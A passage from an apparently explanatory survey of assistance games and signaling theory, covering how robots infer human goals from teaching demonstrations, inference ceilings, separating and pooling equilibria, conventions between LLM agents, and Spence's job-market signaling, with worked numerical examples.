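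An expert working alone makes two paperclips if θ is above 1/2, two staples if θ is below 1/2, and one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. Suppose the robot expects such an expert. If it sees two paperclips, it infers that θ is between 1/2 and 1, with an average of 3/4, so it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, compared with 45 for 90 of either item.

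Now let θ be 0.52. If the person makes two paperclips, as the expert would, they earn 1.04 points and the robot's 90 paperclips add 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If the person makes one of each, they earn only 1 point, but the robot then makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The second choice earns 0.04 points less at first but raises the total by more than 3 points.

The same calculation works for any θ. Two paperclips give a total of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, two staples give 92(1 − θ), and one of each gives 51. One of each is therefore the best choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. The expert would choose it only at a single point in that range.

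If the robot learns that the person behaves this way, it has no reason to change its policy. It now infers from one of each that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, which still averages 1/2, and from two paperclips that θ is above 51/92, which averages 0.78. The players have therefore reached an equilibrium with partial pooling, in which the person's three options divide a continuum of goals into three groups.

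Teaching adds little to the total in this game. Averaged over all values of θ, the total is 69 when the person acts like an expert and about 69.27 when they teach. It would be 69.28 if the robot knew θ from the start. Teaching therefore recovers nearly all of the loss caused by the robot not knowing θ, but that loss is only about 0.28.

This example proves that a robot's assumption that it is watching an expert can give the person a reason to stop acting like one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly over ones that maximize reward. This prediction applies to users who know how the robot learns and can work out the consequences. The teachers in Sumers and colleagues' collecting game, however, mostly just played well.

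A simulated navigation task gives a better idea of how much teaching can help. The simulated person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then starts from a random place and acts alone. The reward is a weighted sum of features of each location, with weights θ. To teach, the person picks the path τ that maximizes

φ(τ) · θ − η · ‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, φ(θ) is the total that the robot would expect from someone with goal θ, and η sets how much the person cares about the match. In one example with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the highest reward was and little else. The teaching path visited both. Across 500 randomly chosen goals, robots lost less reward after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones, whether the reward had three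 features or ten.

The robot in this task was always a literal learner, and the person taught it best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the person's behavior. It learned nothing from any path if it expected random behavior. If it expected perfect behavior, many goals led to the same path, so the person could not show it which goal was right.

### Robots that expect a lesson

A robot could also take the person's teaching into account. The difficulty is that the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the person chooses. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a pair of rules that fit each other. Leaving out the robot's own action, which the person sees before moving, the rules are

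P(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a; θ)),

b′(θ) ∝ P(a | s, b, θ) · b(θ).

The first rule is the noisily rational formula, except that the value Q now also depends on the robot's belief b, because Q includes everything the team will earn after the robot updates to b′. The second is Bayes' rule. The two rules are circular, since Q depends on b′, b′ depends on P, and P depends on Q. A solution is a fixed point, in which the person chooses well given how the robot updates, and the robot updates correctly given how the person chooses. Fisac and colleagues call it a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium and compute it by working backward from the end of the game. The formula has no κ, so the person informs the robot only to the extent that a better informed robot will be more useful.

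An experiment tested this in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. In one scenario, the person wants soup but the robot initially believes they want salad. When the person waits on the second turn, the pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and switches to soup. The literal robot sees the same actions but fails to work out the recipe.

In a version with four recipes, Fisac and colleagues compared two teams. One paired a solo expert with a literal robot, and the other paired a teaching person with a pragmatic robot. The table shows how often each team made the right meal.

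| Simulated person | Solo expert and literal robot | Teaching person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Slightly noisy (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The differences are large, but the comparison changes the person and the robot together, so we can't tell which change caused them. The simulated person also behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts.

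Computing such solutions was slow because the imaginary coordinator had to consider every rule that assigns an action to each goal. With |A_H| actions and |Θ| goals, there are |A_H|^|Θ| such rules. A cook who can add one of two ingredients or wait has three actions, so with six recipes as goals there are 3⁶ = 729 rules, and the coordinator has to combine each of them with each of the robot's actions.

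Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to skip the rules. A Bellman update is the step in which a planner computes the value of acting now from the values of what can follow. A planner who works backward already knows what the robot will do after each of the person's possible actions. Since the person knows θ, their best action for each goal follows directly, and there is no need to try out every rule. If the robot takes action a_R now and follows plan v(a_H) after seeing a_H, the value of its plan in state s with goal θ is

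V(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · V′(s′, θ),

where γ is the discount factor, the maximum runs over the person's actions a_H, the sum runs over next states s′, and V′ is the value of continuing with v(a_H). The planner computes the maximum separately for each goal and has to search only over the robot's actions. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal. To plan for an imperfect person, the planner replaces the maximum with an average over what that person would probably do.

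The new method is much faster even in small kitchens. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than a third of a second. Some later experiments had about 10 billion states.

Malik and colleagues used these tools to study how the players communicate. In one game, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts by adding meat. On the first turn, a solo expert who wants soup picks any of the three ingredients at random, and one who wants a sandwich picks meat or bread. If the literal robot sees the person add bread, its estimate of the probability that they want a sandwich rises only from 50 to 60 percent. In the assistance game's solution, a person who wants soup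 adds tomatoes and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Someone cooking alone would have no reason to wait, but waiting loses no time here because the two cooks can add both portions of bread on the next turn.

They also paired several kinds of simulated people and robots in a game with four recipes. A perfectly rational person who taught got the right meal every time, both with a pragmatic robot and with a literal robot that expected a perfect expert. A perfectly rational solo expert got it 74 percent of the time with the pragmatic robot and 70 percent with the literal one. So the person's teaching accounted for most of the improvement, much as the demonstrator's effort did in Ho and colleagues' experiments with human observers. The pragmatic reading mattered more when the alternative was a literal robot that expected a noisy expert, since the person who taught succeeded only 75 percent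 of the time with that robot.

In a small pilot study, twelve people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots. They knew which one expected to be taught (the pragmatic robot) and which one didn't. Overall, the difference in success could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). The pragmatic robot was clearly better only in the version with five recipes, which each participant played once with each robot. Ten of the twelve preferred the pragmatic robot. Many said they had behaved similarly with both, and one said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. These comments suggest that people may teach even a robot that doesn't expect it, at least in a game with two turns.

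### What a person can't tell a literal robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that some goals are impossible to communicate to a literal learner with a single action, however carefully the person chooses it. Their model stacks four players, each of whom reasons about the one before:

- H0 is a solo expert who ignores the robot.
- R1 is a literal robot that assumes it is watching H0. It usually picks the response with the highest expected value, with some noise.
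- H2 is a teaching person who predicts how R1 will update and respond, and values each action accordingly.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot that assumes it is watching H2.

The limit shows up at R1. Suppose there are two goals, and the true one has k actions that are equally good for someone working alone. The other goal has m such actions, which include all k of the first. If H0 is perfectly rational, they take any given one of these actions with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the other. Starting from a belief b in the true goal, R1 moves by Bayes' rule to

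b · m / (b · m + (1 − b) · k).

This is less than 1 unless R1 was already certain. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it an inference ceiling. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality. When m = k, R1 learns nothing from the action.

The same ceiling applied in the lawn example, where k was 1 and m was 2, so one walk along the pavement could raise the literal robot's belief in "keep off" only to 2/3.

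A ceiling matters when it is too low to change what the robot does. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a person and a robot take turns building a structure from four blocks. The person has placed the first block and the robot has put the second on top of it. They can finish a wide shape by adding two blocks beside this tower, or a tall shape by adding one beside it and one on top, in either order. The person moves next and the robot places the last block. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

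Say the person wants the wide shape, and the robot's initial belief in it is b. Only a block beside the tower is right for the wide shape, so k = 1, while either placement is right for the tall one, so m = 2. If the person puts a block beside the tower, R1's belief in the wide shape becomes

2b / (1 + b).

R1 will put the last block beside the tower only if this belief is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is 0.2, the belief rises only to 1/3, so R1 puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person instead puts their own block on top, R1 becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it by putting the last block beside the tower. Both moves therefore lead to the wrong structure when b is below 1/3.

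Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible over the short term, meaning that the person can't correct its course. The conclusion depends on the person having few moves, since they can't speak, switch the robot off or remove a block. The analysis also excludes odd moves, such as putting a block far away from the tower, because these are extremely unlikely under either goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and do nothing. An odd move might therefore be the best one available to a person who is about to get the wrong structure.

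### How teaching removes the ceiling

H2 can do something that H0 can't, which is to distinguish between actions that are equally good for the task but lead R1 to respond differently. Suppose again that b is 0.2, and set R1's own reliability, β_R, to 1. R1 then responds to a block beside the tower by adding another one there 34 percent of the time. If it sees a block on top, it adds another on top 12 percent of the time. Those responses give H2 the following expected points:

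| The person wants | Value of a block beside the tower | Value of a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the wide shape should put their block beside the tower, as before. Someone who wants the tall shape used to be indifferent, but now prefers to put theirs on top, because a block beside the tower might lead R1 to think they want the wide shape. The two goals now have different best actions, so if H2 is perfectly rational, R3 can be certain of the goal after one move. When the goal is the wide shape, R3 completes it even if it initially thought that shape was very unlikely.

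The signal works only if someone who wants the tall shape avoids the ambiguous move, even though R1 would probably have done the right thing after it. They have a reason to avoid it only because R1 is noisy. If R1 always chose its best response, it would complete the tall shape after either move, so the person would be indifferent again and the signal would disappear. The advantage of the clearer move is 0.44 points when β_R is 1 but only about 0.0025 points when β_R is 10. When b is below 1/3, the advantage shrinks exponentially as β_R grows, so the person's reliability has to grow exponentially to keep the signal clear.

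The assumption that the person is perfectly rational therefore matters. With b = 0.2 and β_R = 1, R3 is only 31 percent confident in the wide shape if it assumes H2 chooses with β = 1. This is below the literal robot's ceiling, so R3 would also build the wrong structure. If it assumes β = 5, its confidence rises to 71 percent and it builds the right one.

### When teaching is free

In the block game, neither signal makes the task harder. A block beside the tower is correct for the wide shape and a block on top is correct for the tall one, so the team can still earn both remaining points. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this zero-cost pedagogy. It requires that, for every goal, each action that signals the goal still lets the team earn as much as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start. The paperclip game doesn't meet this condition, because a person with θ = 0.52 has to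 give up 0.04 to signal their goal. It also has infinitely many goals and only three actions.

If teaching doesn't reduce the reward and each goal has its own signals, a single round of reasoning about each other is enough. The theorem covers the limit in which both players are perfectly rational. R3 learns the goal from the person's action, so from then on the team gets as much reward as a fully informed team would. No pair of policies can do better, whatever the goal is. Because the players share a payoff, neither can gain by deviating alone. H2 and R3 are therefore in equilibrium, which signaling theory calls a separating equilibrium, and adding a person who anticipates R3, a robot that anticipates that person, and so on would not increase the reward.

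Checking whether a situation meets the conditions takes little computation. The amount grows with the number of goals times the number of actions each player has, so the algorithm doesn't have to plan over all the beliefs the robot might hold.

The conditions are strict, though, because every goal needs at least one action that signals it alone. There can't be more goals than actions the person could take at that moment. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work the case in which an action signals several goals and the person has to narrow them down over several steps. They checked their results by computing the robot's beliefs in the block game for a range of starting points, without human participants. They also cite the ceiling in reply to the criticism that pragmatic learners are fragile, but a robot's advantage over R1 in this game isn't evidence of how often real users behave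 like H2.

### More goals than actions

Most tasks give people many steps in which to make a goal clear. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) simulated two robot arms that arrange three blocks, with 35 possible goals. Say the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the teacher wants to show "blue next to green". Moving the blue block to the green one would also put it near the red one. Moving the green block to the blue one shows the goal more clearly because it leaves the red block behind.

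Their teacher learned to give such lessons by practicing on itself, receiving extra reward whenever it could correctly infer its own goal from its own movements. When one arrangement could satisfy two goals, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a teacher without the practice. The learner could practice in the same way. The table shows how often the learner correctly inferred the teacher's goal.

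| Who practiced | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31% | 75% |
| Teacher only | 50% | 80% |
| Learner only | 61% | 76% |
| Both | 69% | 85% |

Practice helped most when demonstrations were scarce, and the learner's practice then helped more than the teacher's. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call this learner pragmatic, but it doesn't assume that anyone is teaching it. It interprets every demonstration using its own policy, and practice makes that policy easier to interpret. Neither robot has a model of the other. The teacher also told the learner whether each guess was right, which a person may not have the patience to do thousands of times.

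*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) probably describes the largest assistance game tested with real people. An assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and about 20,000 possible actions, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely learned to help. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm instead trains a neural network to predict the house and the person's next action, and uses the predictions to plan ahead. The resulting assistant built about a quarter of the house. A simulated person working with it needed 158 actions instead of 200, and together they finished more of the house.

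In tests, real players needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human expert's help and 4.0 for the human expert. Players liked how it handled corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues made the game manageable by dropping the mutual reasoning between person and assistant. They fixed a model of the person in advance and trained the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. The simulated person doesn't plan around what the assistant will infer, so any teaching it does has to come from the recordings of real players used to build the model.

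Those recordings cover 18 sessions with five people, who built alone in half of them and with an experienced human helper in the other half. Laidlaw and colleagues scored models by how badly they predicted people's actions. On the sessions with a helper, a model trained on people building alone scored 2.15, and one trained on the helper sessions scored 2.06. People apparently changed their behavior only a little when they had help, but the sample is small, and prediction scores could easily miss a few important signals. A noisily rational model did much worse, scoring more than 12. It also completed 79 percent of a house in the first three minutes, compared with 25 percent for real people. This is a problem for the equilibrium models, which use the noisily rational formula to interpret a person's actions.

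Language-model assistants face a similar choice of how to model the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the assistant can either ask a question or act on its best guess. The assistant keeps a list of the user's possible intentions, written in ordinary language and weighted by how well they fit the conversation. It predicts how the user would answer a question and how much better it could act afterward, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's trouble. On household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which asked about five times as many. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often calculated that it was better to answer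 first and let them correct it.

The users in these tests were also language models, with fixed habits of answering and correcting. How developers build these simulated users matters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares simulators that are only instructed to play a user with simulators fine-tuned for the role. Using a larger language model as the simulator produced significantly better assistants when it was fine-tuned, but not when it was only instructed, so a more fluent simulated user isn't necessarily more realistic.

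Assuming a fixed model of the person also avoids the question of how two players without a shared language would come to understand each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play the same game repeatedly while the person's goal changes each round. The assistant sees the person's action and the reward they both receive, but never the goal. The person's actions have to both earn reward and come to mean something to the assistant.

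Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give both players efficient learning rules that guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks toward zero. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which is widely believed to be false. The guarantee requires the person to follow a rule too, planning for both players and changing their own policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. If the players agree on a code in advance, the shortfall shrinks faster, but the 63 percent stays the same.

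## When behavior separates goals and when it pools them

In the block game, each shape had its own move, so a pragmatic robot could infer from a single move which shape the person wanted. But people with different goals often do the same thing. This can happen for different reasons, and what would help depends on the reason.

### Why different goals can look alike

Sometimes one behavior is best for both goals. A commuter who wants the fastest route and one who wants the prettiest will both take the coast road if it is the fastest and the prettiest. Watching them for another month won't reveal which goal each has, but watching them in a different environment will, such as during a week when roadworks slow the coast road down. (The inference ceiling in the block game was a milder case, in which two goals shared some of their best moves.) This pooling is harmless as long as the learner only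 has to drive the same road under the same conditions.

In other cases there are fewer behaviors than goals. The person in the paperclip game had infinitely many possible goals and three options, so partial pooling was the best they could do. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) studies a game in which a sender sees one of M₁ equally likely states and sends one of M₂ signals, and both players win if the receiver guesses the state. Its results imply that no code can succeed more often than min(M₁, M₂) / M₁. A cook with six possible recipes and three possible actions can therefore convey the right recipe with one action at most half the time. Using two actions in a row gives nine possible sequences, which is enough for six recipes if both cooks know what each sequence means.

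People may also behave alike because of how the learner would respond if they didn't, as the casual listeners did when they played the album to get concert tickets. Only this kind of pooling is strategic. If nobody were watching, the casual listeners would turn the album off, but the commuters would still take the coast road.

Extra signals don't help against strategic pooling. In *Information Revelation Through Signalling* (Deori and Kulkarni, 2022), the sender has as many signals as there are types and chooses its signaling strategy first, and the receiver tries to identify as many types as possible. The paper links types in a graph based only on the sender's payoffs. In equilibrium, the sender divides the types into groups whose members are all linked to one another, and sends one signal per group. The receiver is guaranteed to identify only as many types as the smallest possible number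 of such groups. If that number is one, every equilibrium is pooling. Getting more information from this sender requires changing its incentives.

Strategic pooling can occur even without a conflict of interest. People with different goals may behave alike, even though they would gain from being told apart, because they expect the learner to misread any other behavior.

### The lawn game with costs

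The delivery robot from the earlier example again starts with a probability of 1/2 that the homeowner permits walking on the lawn. This time the homeowner's own walk also affects the payoff. Taking the pavement is worth 0, and walking on the grass is worth −0.5 if it is permitted (wet shoes) and −1 if it is forbidden (wet shoes and flattened seedlings). The robot sees the walk and then either crosses the lawn or goes round. Crossing is worth 2 if it is permitted and −4 if it is forbidden, and going round is worth 0. The homeowner and the robot both receive the sum of the payoffs from the homeowner's walk and the robot's choice, so this is a common-payoff game.

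By the time the robot moves, the homeowner has already paid for the walk, so only the value of crossing matters. If the robot's belief in "permitted" is p, crossing is better than going round when

2p − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3.

At the prior of 1/2, crossing would be worth −1 on average, so a robot that has learned nothing goes round.

Suppose homeowners who permit the robot to cross the grass walk on it themselves, and those who forbid it take the pavement. The robot then crosses if it sees the homeowner walk on the grass and goes round otherwise. A homeowner who permits crossing gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and would get 0 by taking the pavement. A homeowner who forbids it gets 0, and would get −1 − 4 = −5 by walking on the grass. Neither gains by switching, so this is a separating equilibrium. Its expected payoff is 1/2 · 1.5 + 1/2 · 0 = 0.75.

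The code also works in reverse. If only homeowners who forbid the robot to cross the grass walk on it themselves, the robot should cross when it sees a homeowner take the pavement. A homeowner who permits crossing gets 2 and would get −0.5 by switching. One who forbids it gets −1 and would get −4 by switching, because the robot would then cross the lawn. The expected payoff is 1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · (−1) = 0.5. This code is plausible, since people do walk up to things to warn others off them.

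Finally, every homeowner might take the pavement. The robot then learns nothing and goes round, and the expected payoff is 0. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on the robot's off-path belief, which is the probability it would assign to the homeowner permitting it to cross if it saw a walk on the grass. If that probability is below 2/3, the robot would still go round, so a homeowner who permits crossing would get wet shoes and gain nothing by walking on the grass. If it is higher, the robot would cross, and that homeowner would switch to the grass and get 1.5.

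| Equilibrium | Homeowner who permits | Homeowner who forbids | Robot crosses after | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass means "permitted" | Grass | Pavement | Grass | 0.75 |
| Grass means "forbidden" | Pavement | Grass | Pavement | 0.5 |
| Pooling | Pavement | Pavement | Neither | 0 |

Another equilibrium, with partial pooling, is worse than no communication at all. Homeowners who permit crossing always take the pavement, those who forbid it walk on the grass half the time, and the robot crosses after a quarter of pavement walks. Seeing a homeowner take the pavement raises the robot's belief that crossing is permitted to exactly 2/3, which makes it indifferent between crossing and not crossing. A homeowner who forbids crossing loses 1 on average whether they take the grass or the pavement. The expected payoff is −0.25.

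If a homeowner who permits walking on the grass loses c by doing it, that homeowner gets 2 − c by signaling and 0 by taking the pavement, so the better code stops being an equilibrium once c exceeds 2. The reversed code survives because it never requires this homeowner to walk on the grass. It is already the better of the two once c exceeds 1, because the team does better when the signal falls to the homeowner who loses less by walking on the grass.

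### Can the robot stay skeptical?

The pooling equilibrium depends on the robot suspecting that the grass is forbidden if it sees the homeowner walking on it. This belief is odd because a homeowner who forbids walking on the grass would lose by doing so however the robot responded, getting −1 at best instead of 0, while one who permits it could gain.

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps turned this idea into a rule, the intuitive criterion, in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). After an unused signal, the receiver should assign probability zero to any type that couldn't beat its equilibrium payoff by sending it, even if the receiver responded as favorably as it sensibly could. The equilibrium fails if some type would then be sure to gain by sending the signal. In the lawn game, the rule requires the robot to believe "permitted" with probability 1 after a walk on the grass, so the robot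 crosses, the homeowner who permits it gains 1.5, and the pooling equilibrium fails.

In *Lecture 3*, slides for an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) explains the criterion as an implicit speech. The homeowner on the grass in effect tells the robot to conclude that walking there is permitted, because otherwise they would have no reason to be there. Wolitzky also gives the standard objection that if players can make such speeches, the speeches and the conclusions drawn from them should be part of the game.

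The intuitive criterion is also fairly weak, because it rules nothing out when both types could gain from the unused signal. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) gives an example. A sender of high or low type can either stay out and get 0 or come in. If the receiver welcomes a sender who comes in, the high type gets 2 and the low type gets 1. If not, they get −2 and −3. Both types staying out is an equilibrium if the receiver assumes that anyone who comes in is probably low. The intuitive criterion allows that assumption, since a low type could gain from a welcome. A stricter rule called D1 forbids it, because any response that would tempt the low type to come in would tempt the high type even more.

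Fudenberg and He replace these arguments about what a receiver should believe with a model of learning. Senders start out pessimistic and can learn how the receiver responds only by coming in. If they care only about the present, both types stay out forever and the pooling persists. If they are patient enough, they experiment. The high type keeps trying at least as long as the low type, because it always gets 1 more from coming in, and the receiver eventually learns that senders who come in are often the high type. With one set of starting beliefs, senders were patient enough if they valued the next round at 92 percent of the current one.

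In a general version with large populations of patient, long-lived players, Fudenberg and He prove that stable outcomes in pure strategies generally must satisfy the intuitive criterion's restriction on beliefs. In the lawn game, a patient homeowner who permits walking would occasionally risk 0.5 for the chance of 1.5 on every later visit, while one who forbids it would never try. But the receiver in the example sees which type sent which signal after each round. A delivery robot that sees someone walking on the grass may never get the feedback it needs to learn whether walking there was permitted.

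### Two codes for one lawn

None of this affects the reversed code, because both kinds of walk occur in it. Bayes' rule therefore determines every belief, and there are no off-path beliefs to object to.

The philosopher David Lewis studied the choice between such codes in *Convention* (1969). In his signaling games, both players want the same act in each state, and the signals have no meaning at the start. Lewis called the players' strategies a signaling system when each state has its own signal and the receiver always acts correctly. Even the smallest such game has two signaling systems. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) illustrates this with a game where message 0 can stand for state 0 and message 1 for state 1, or the other way round. Signals have no costs in Lewis's games, so the two systems are equally good. In the lawn game, the costs make one code better, but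 the other is still stable.

Lewis defines a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. The solution sustains itself because nobody has reason to depart from it while others conform. People also have to know that the others expect them to conform, know that this is known, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) notes that almost every part of this definition has since drawn criticism. One proposal treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a solution is to emerge. By that standard, "grass means permitted" is less arbitrary than its reverse, but a robot in a neighborhood that used the reverse would still have to follow the local code.

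Players without a convention may look for a focal point, a solution that stands out, so each player expects the other to pick it too. In the lawn game, the code with the higher payoff is an obvious candidate. The idea of a focal point comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work Lewis drew on.

Another possible starting point is what a literal learner would conclude. People have less reason to avoid the grass when walking on it is permitted, so seeing someone do it raises the literal robot's belief in "permitted" a little, to 58 percent at β = 1 and 69 percent at β = 2. If β is above about 1.76, this is enough for the robot to cross. A teaching homeowner who permits it then has reason to walk on the grass, and the pair reach the better code after one round of reasoning about each other. With a lower β, the robot avoids the grass no matter what it sees, so everyone takes the pavement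 and the pair stay in the pooling equilibrium. A literal starting point never leads to the reversed code, which is an argument for building literal learners even if people will later teach them.

### Which equilibria learners reach

Players can also arrive at a code without reasoning about it. In Hu and colleagues' model, the sender and receiver pick each option with a probability proportional to how often it has succeeded so far. Earlier work had proved that with two states and two signals, this habit eventually produces a perfect code. Hu and colleagues prove that with more states, players can get stuck using several signals for one state and a single signal for several others, even when there are enough signals to go around. For example, with five states and five signals, one state may take up two signals while two other states share one, so communication succeeds 80 percent of the time.

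A population can also end up with more than one code. According to *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022), models in which agents meet at random always end with the whole population sharing one of the two codes. When agents choose their own partners, groups with different codes can form and remain stable. A robot trained on one household's signals could therefore misread another household's.

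In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (November 2026) study where standard learning algorithms end up when they repeatedly shift each player's strategy toward whatever currently gives a higher payoff. Where they end up depends mainly on whether an equilibrium is strict, meaning that each type would lose by changing its signal and the receiver would lose by changing any response. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that two common families of algorithm converge to any strict equilibrium in which every signal is used, provided they start close enough to it. They also show that the usual conditions for convergence from any starting point can fail in a game with only two types, two signals and two responses.

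Their experiments cover seven kinds of small game and four algorithms, with 50 runs each from starting points near an equilibrium and 50 from random ones. One game had two opposite separating codes, worth 4 and 2 to the sender. Every run reached one of them, and the starting point determined which. The same happened in a game with one separating and one pooling equilibrium. When there were several pooling equilibria and no separating one, between 48 and 98 percent of runs reached a pooling equilibrium.

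Equilibria that require randomizing were much harder to reach. In a game with only such equilibria, three of the four algorithms failed in every run. The fourth, which takes an extra step in the direction it predicts the payoffs will push it, always succeeded. With four types instead of two, it was still the only one that worked, but it typically needed almost 10,000 steps from starting points near the equilibrium, up from about 40.

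Both separating codes in the lawn game are strict equilibria, so the theorem applies to both. It guarantees convergence from slightly further away for the reversed code, even though that code is worse. The size of the region depends on how much a player loses by deviating, and the smallest such loss is 2 in the reversed code and 1.5 in the better one. The partial-pooling equilibrium isn't strict, so learners probably wouldn't stay there.

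Pooling on the pavement is also strict if the robot is skeptical enough, but the theorem doesn't cover it because nobody uses the grass. It can fail under mirror ascent with a step size of 1, one of the tested algorithms. If homeowners of both types start out walking on the grass equally rarely and the robot almost never crosses, each update multiplies the odds of walking on the grass by about 0.61 for a homeowner who permits it and 0.37 for one who forbids it. Walks on the grass become rarer, but a growing share of them come from homeowners who permit them. After two updates that share is 73 percent, above the robot's threshold, so the robot begins to shift toward crossing after a walk on the grass, and the pooling ends.

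This works because the algorithm calculates the robot's best response even to walks that almost never happen. If the probability of a walk on the grass falls to exactly zero, which another of the algorithms allows, Sahitaj and colleagues' code resets the robot's belief to the prior. The prior in the lawn game is 1/2, so the robot goes round and the pooling holds. A robot that learns only from walks it has seen would likewise have little beyond its prior for interpreting a walk on the grass.

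### Partners who want the same thing

The lawn game's players always have the same payoff, but this doesn't guarantee that they will use the same code. They can settle on the better code, the worse one or no communication at all, and they could also fail to settle on anything. If the homeowner follows the better code and the robot follows the reversed one, the robot crosses exactly when it shouldn't, and the expected payoff is 1/2 · (−0.5) + 1/2 · (−4) = −2.25.

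*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a game played by pairs of language models. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which. Each player gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also quit for a small reward. Partners who shared a code for the light could score 10, but partners who have never agreed on one do best to remove the wall and score a certain 5.

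Many of the models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then chose "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called it the natural convention that "on" meant the dog. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made things worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 percent of the time to about 5 percent, and almost always turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Newer models weren't reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Players consistently removed the wall when both were given the same written principles for coordinating with strangers.

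So a feeling that a code is natural is poor evidence that a partner shares it. People who use elaborate codes successfully have often learned them from one another. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, measured reliance on such codes in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on a limited number of hints. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. In 425 games by people from an online community, cards failed 26 percentage points less often than calculated. The gap was less than 2 points for agents trained to interpret past moves only literally, and 22 points for the most convention-reliant agents.

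The people had their largest advantage when a hint about one card meant that the partner should play a different one. After color hints of this kind, they beat the literal calculation by 61 points, while the best agents beat it by 14. Nobody could work out such a meaning from the hint alone, but the community publishes its conventions and teaches them to new players.

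## When the cost of a signal keeps it honest

Unlike Hanabi players, who win or lose together, job applicants have a reason to mislead, because every applicant wants the employer to think they are good at the job. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that an employer can still learn from what applicants do, as long as acting like a good applicant takes too much effort or money to be worthwhile for a bad one.

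### Spence's job applicants

In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 for the employer and others produce 2. Workers know which group they belong to, but the employer can't tell. A worker can get any amount of education, y. This costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Education doesn't affect how much anyone produces.

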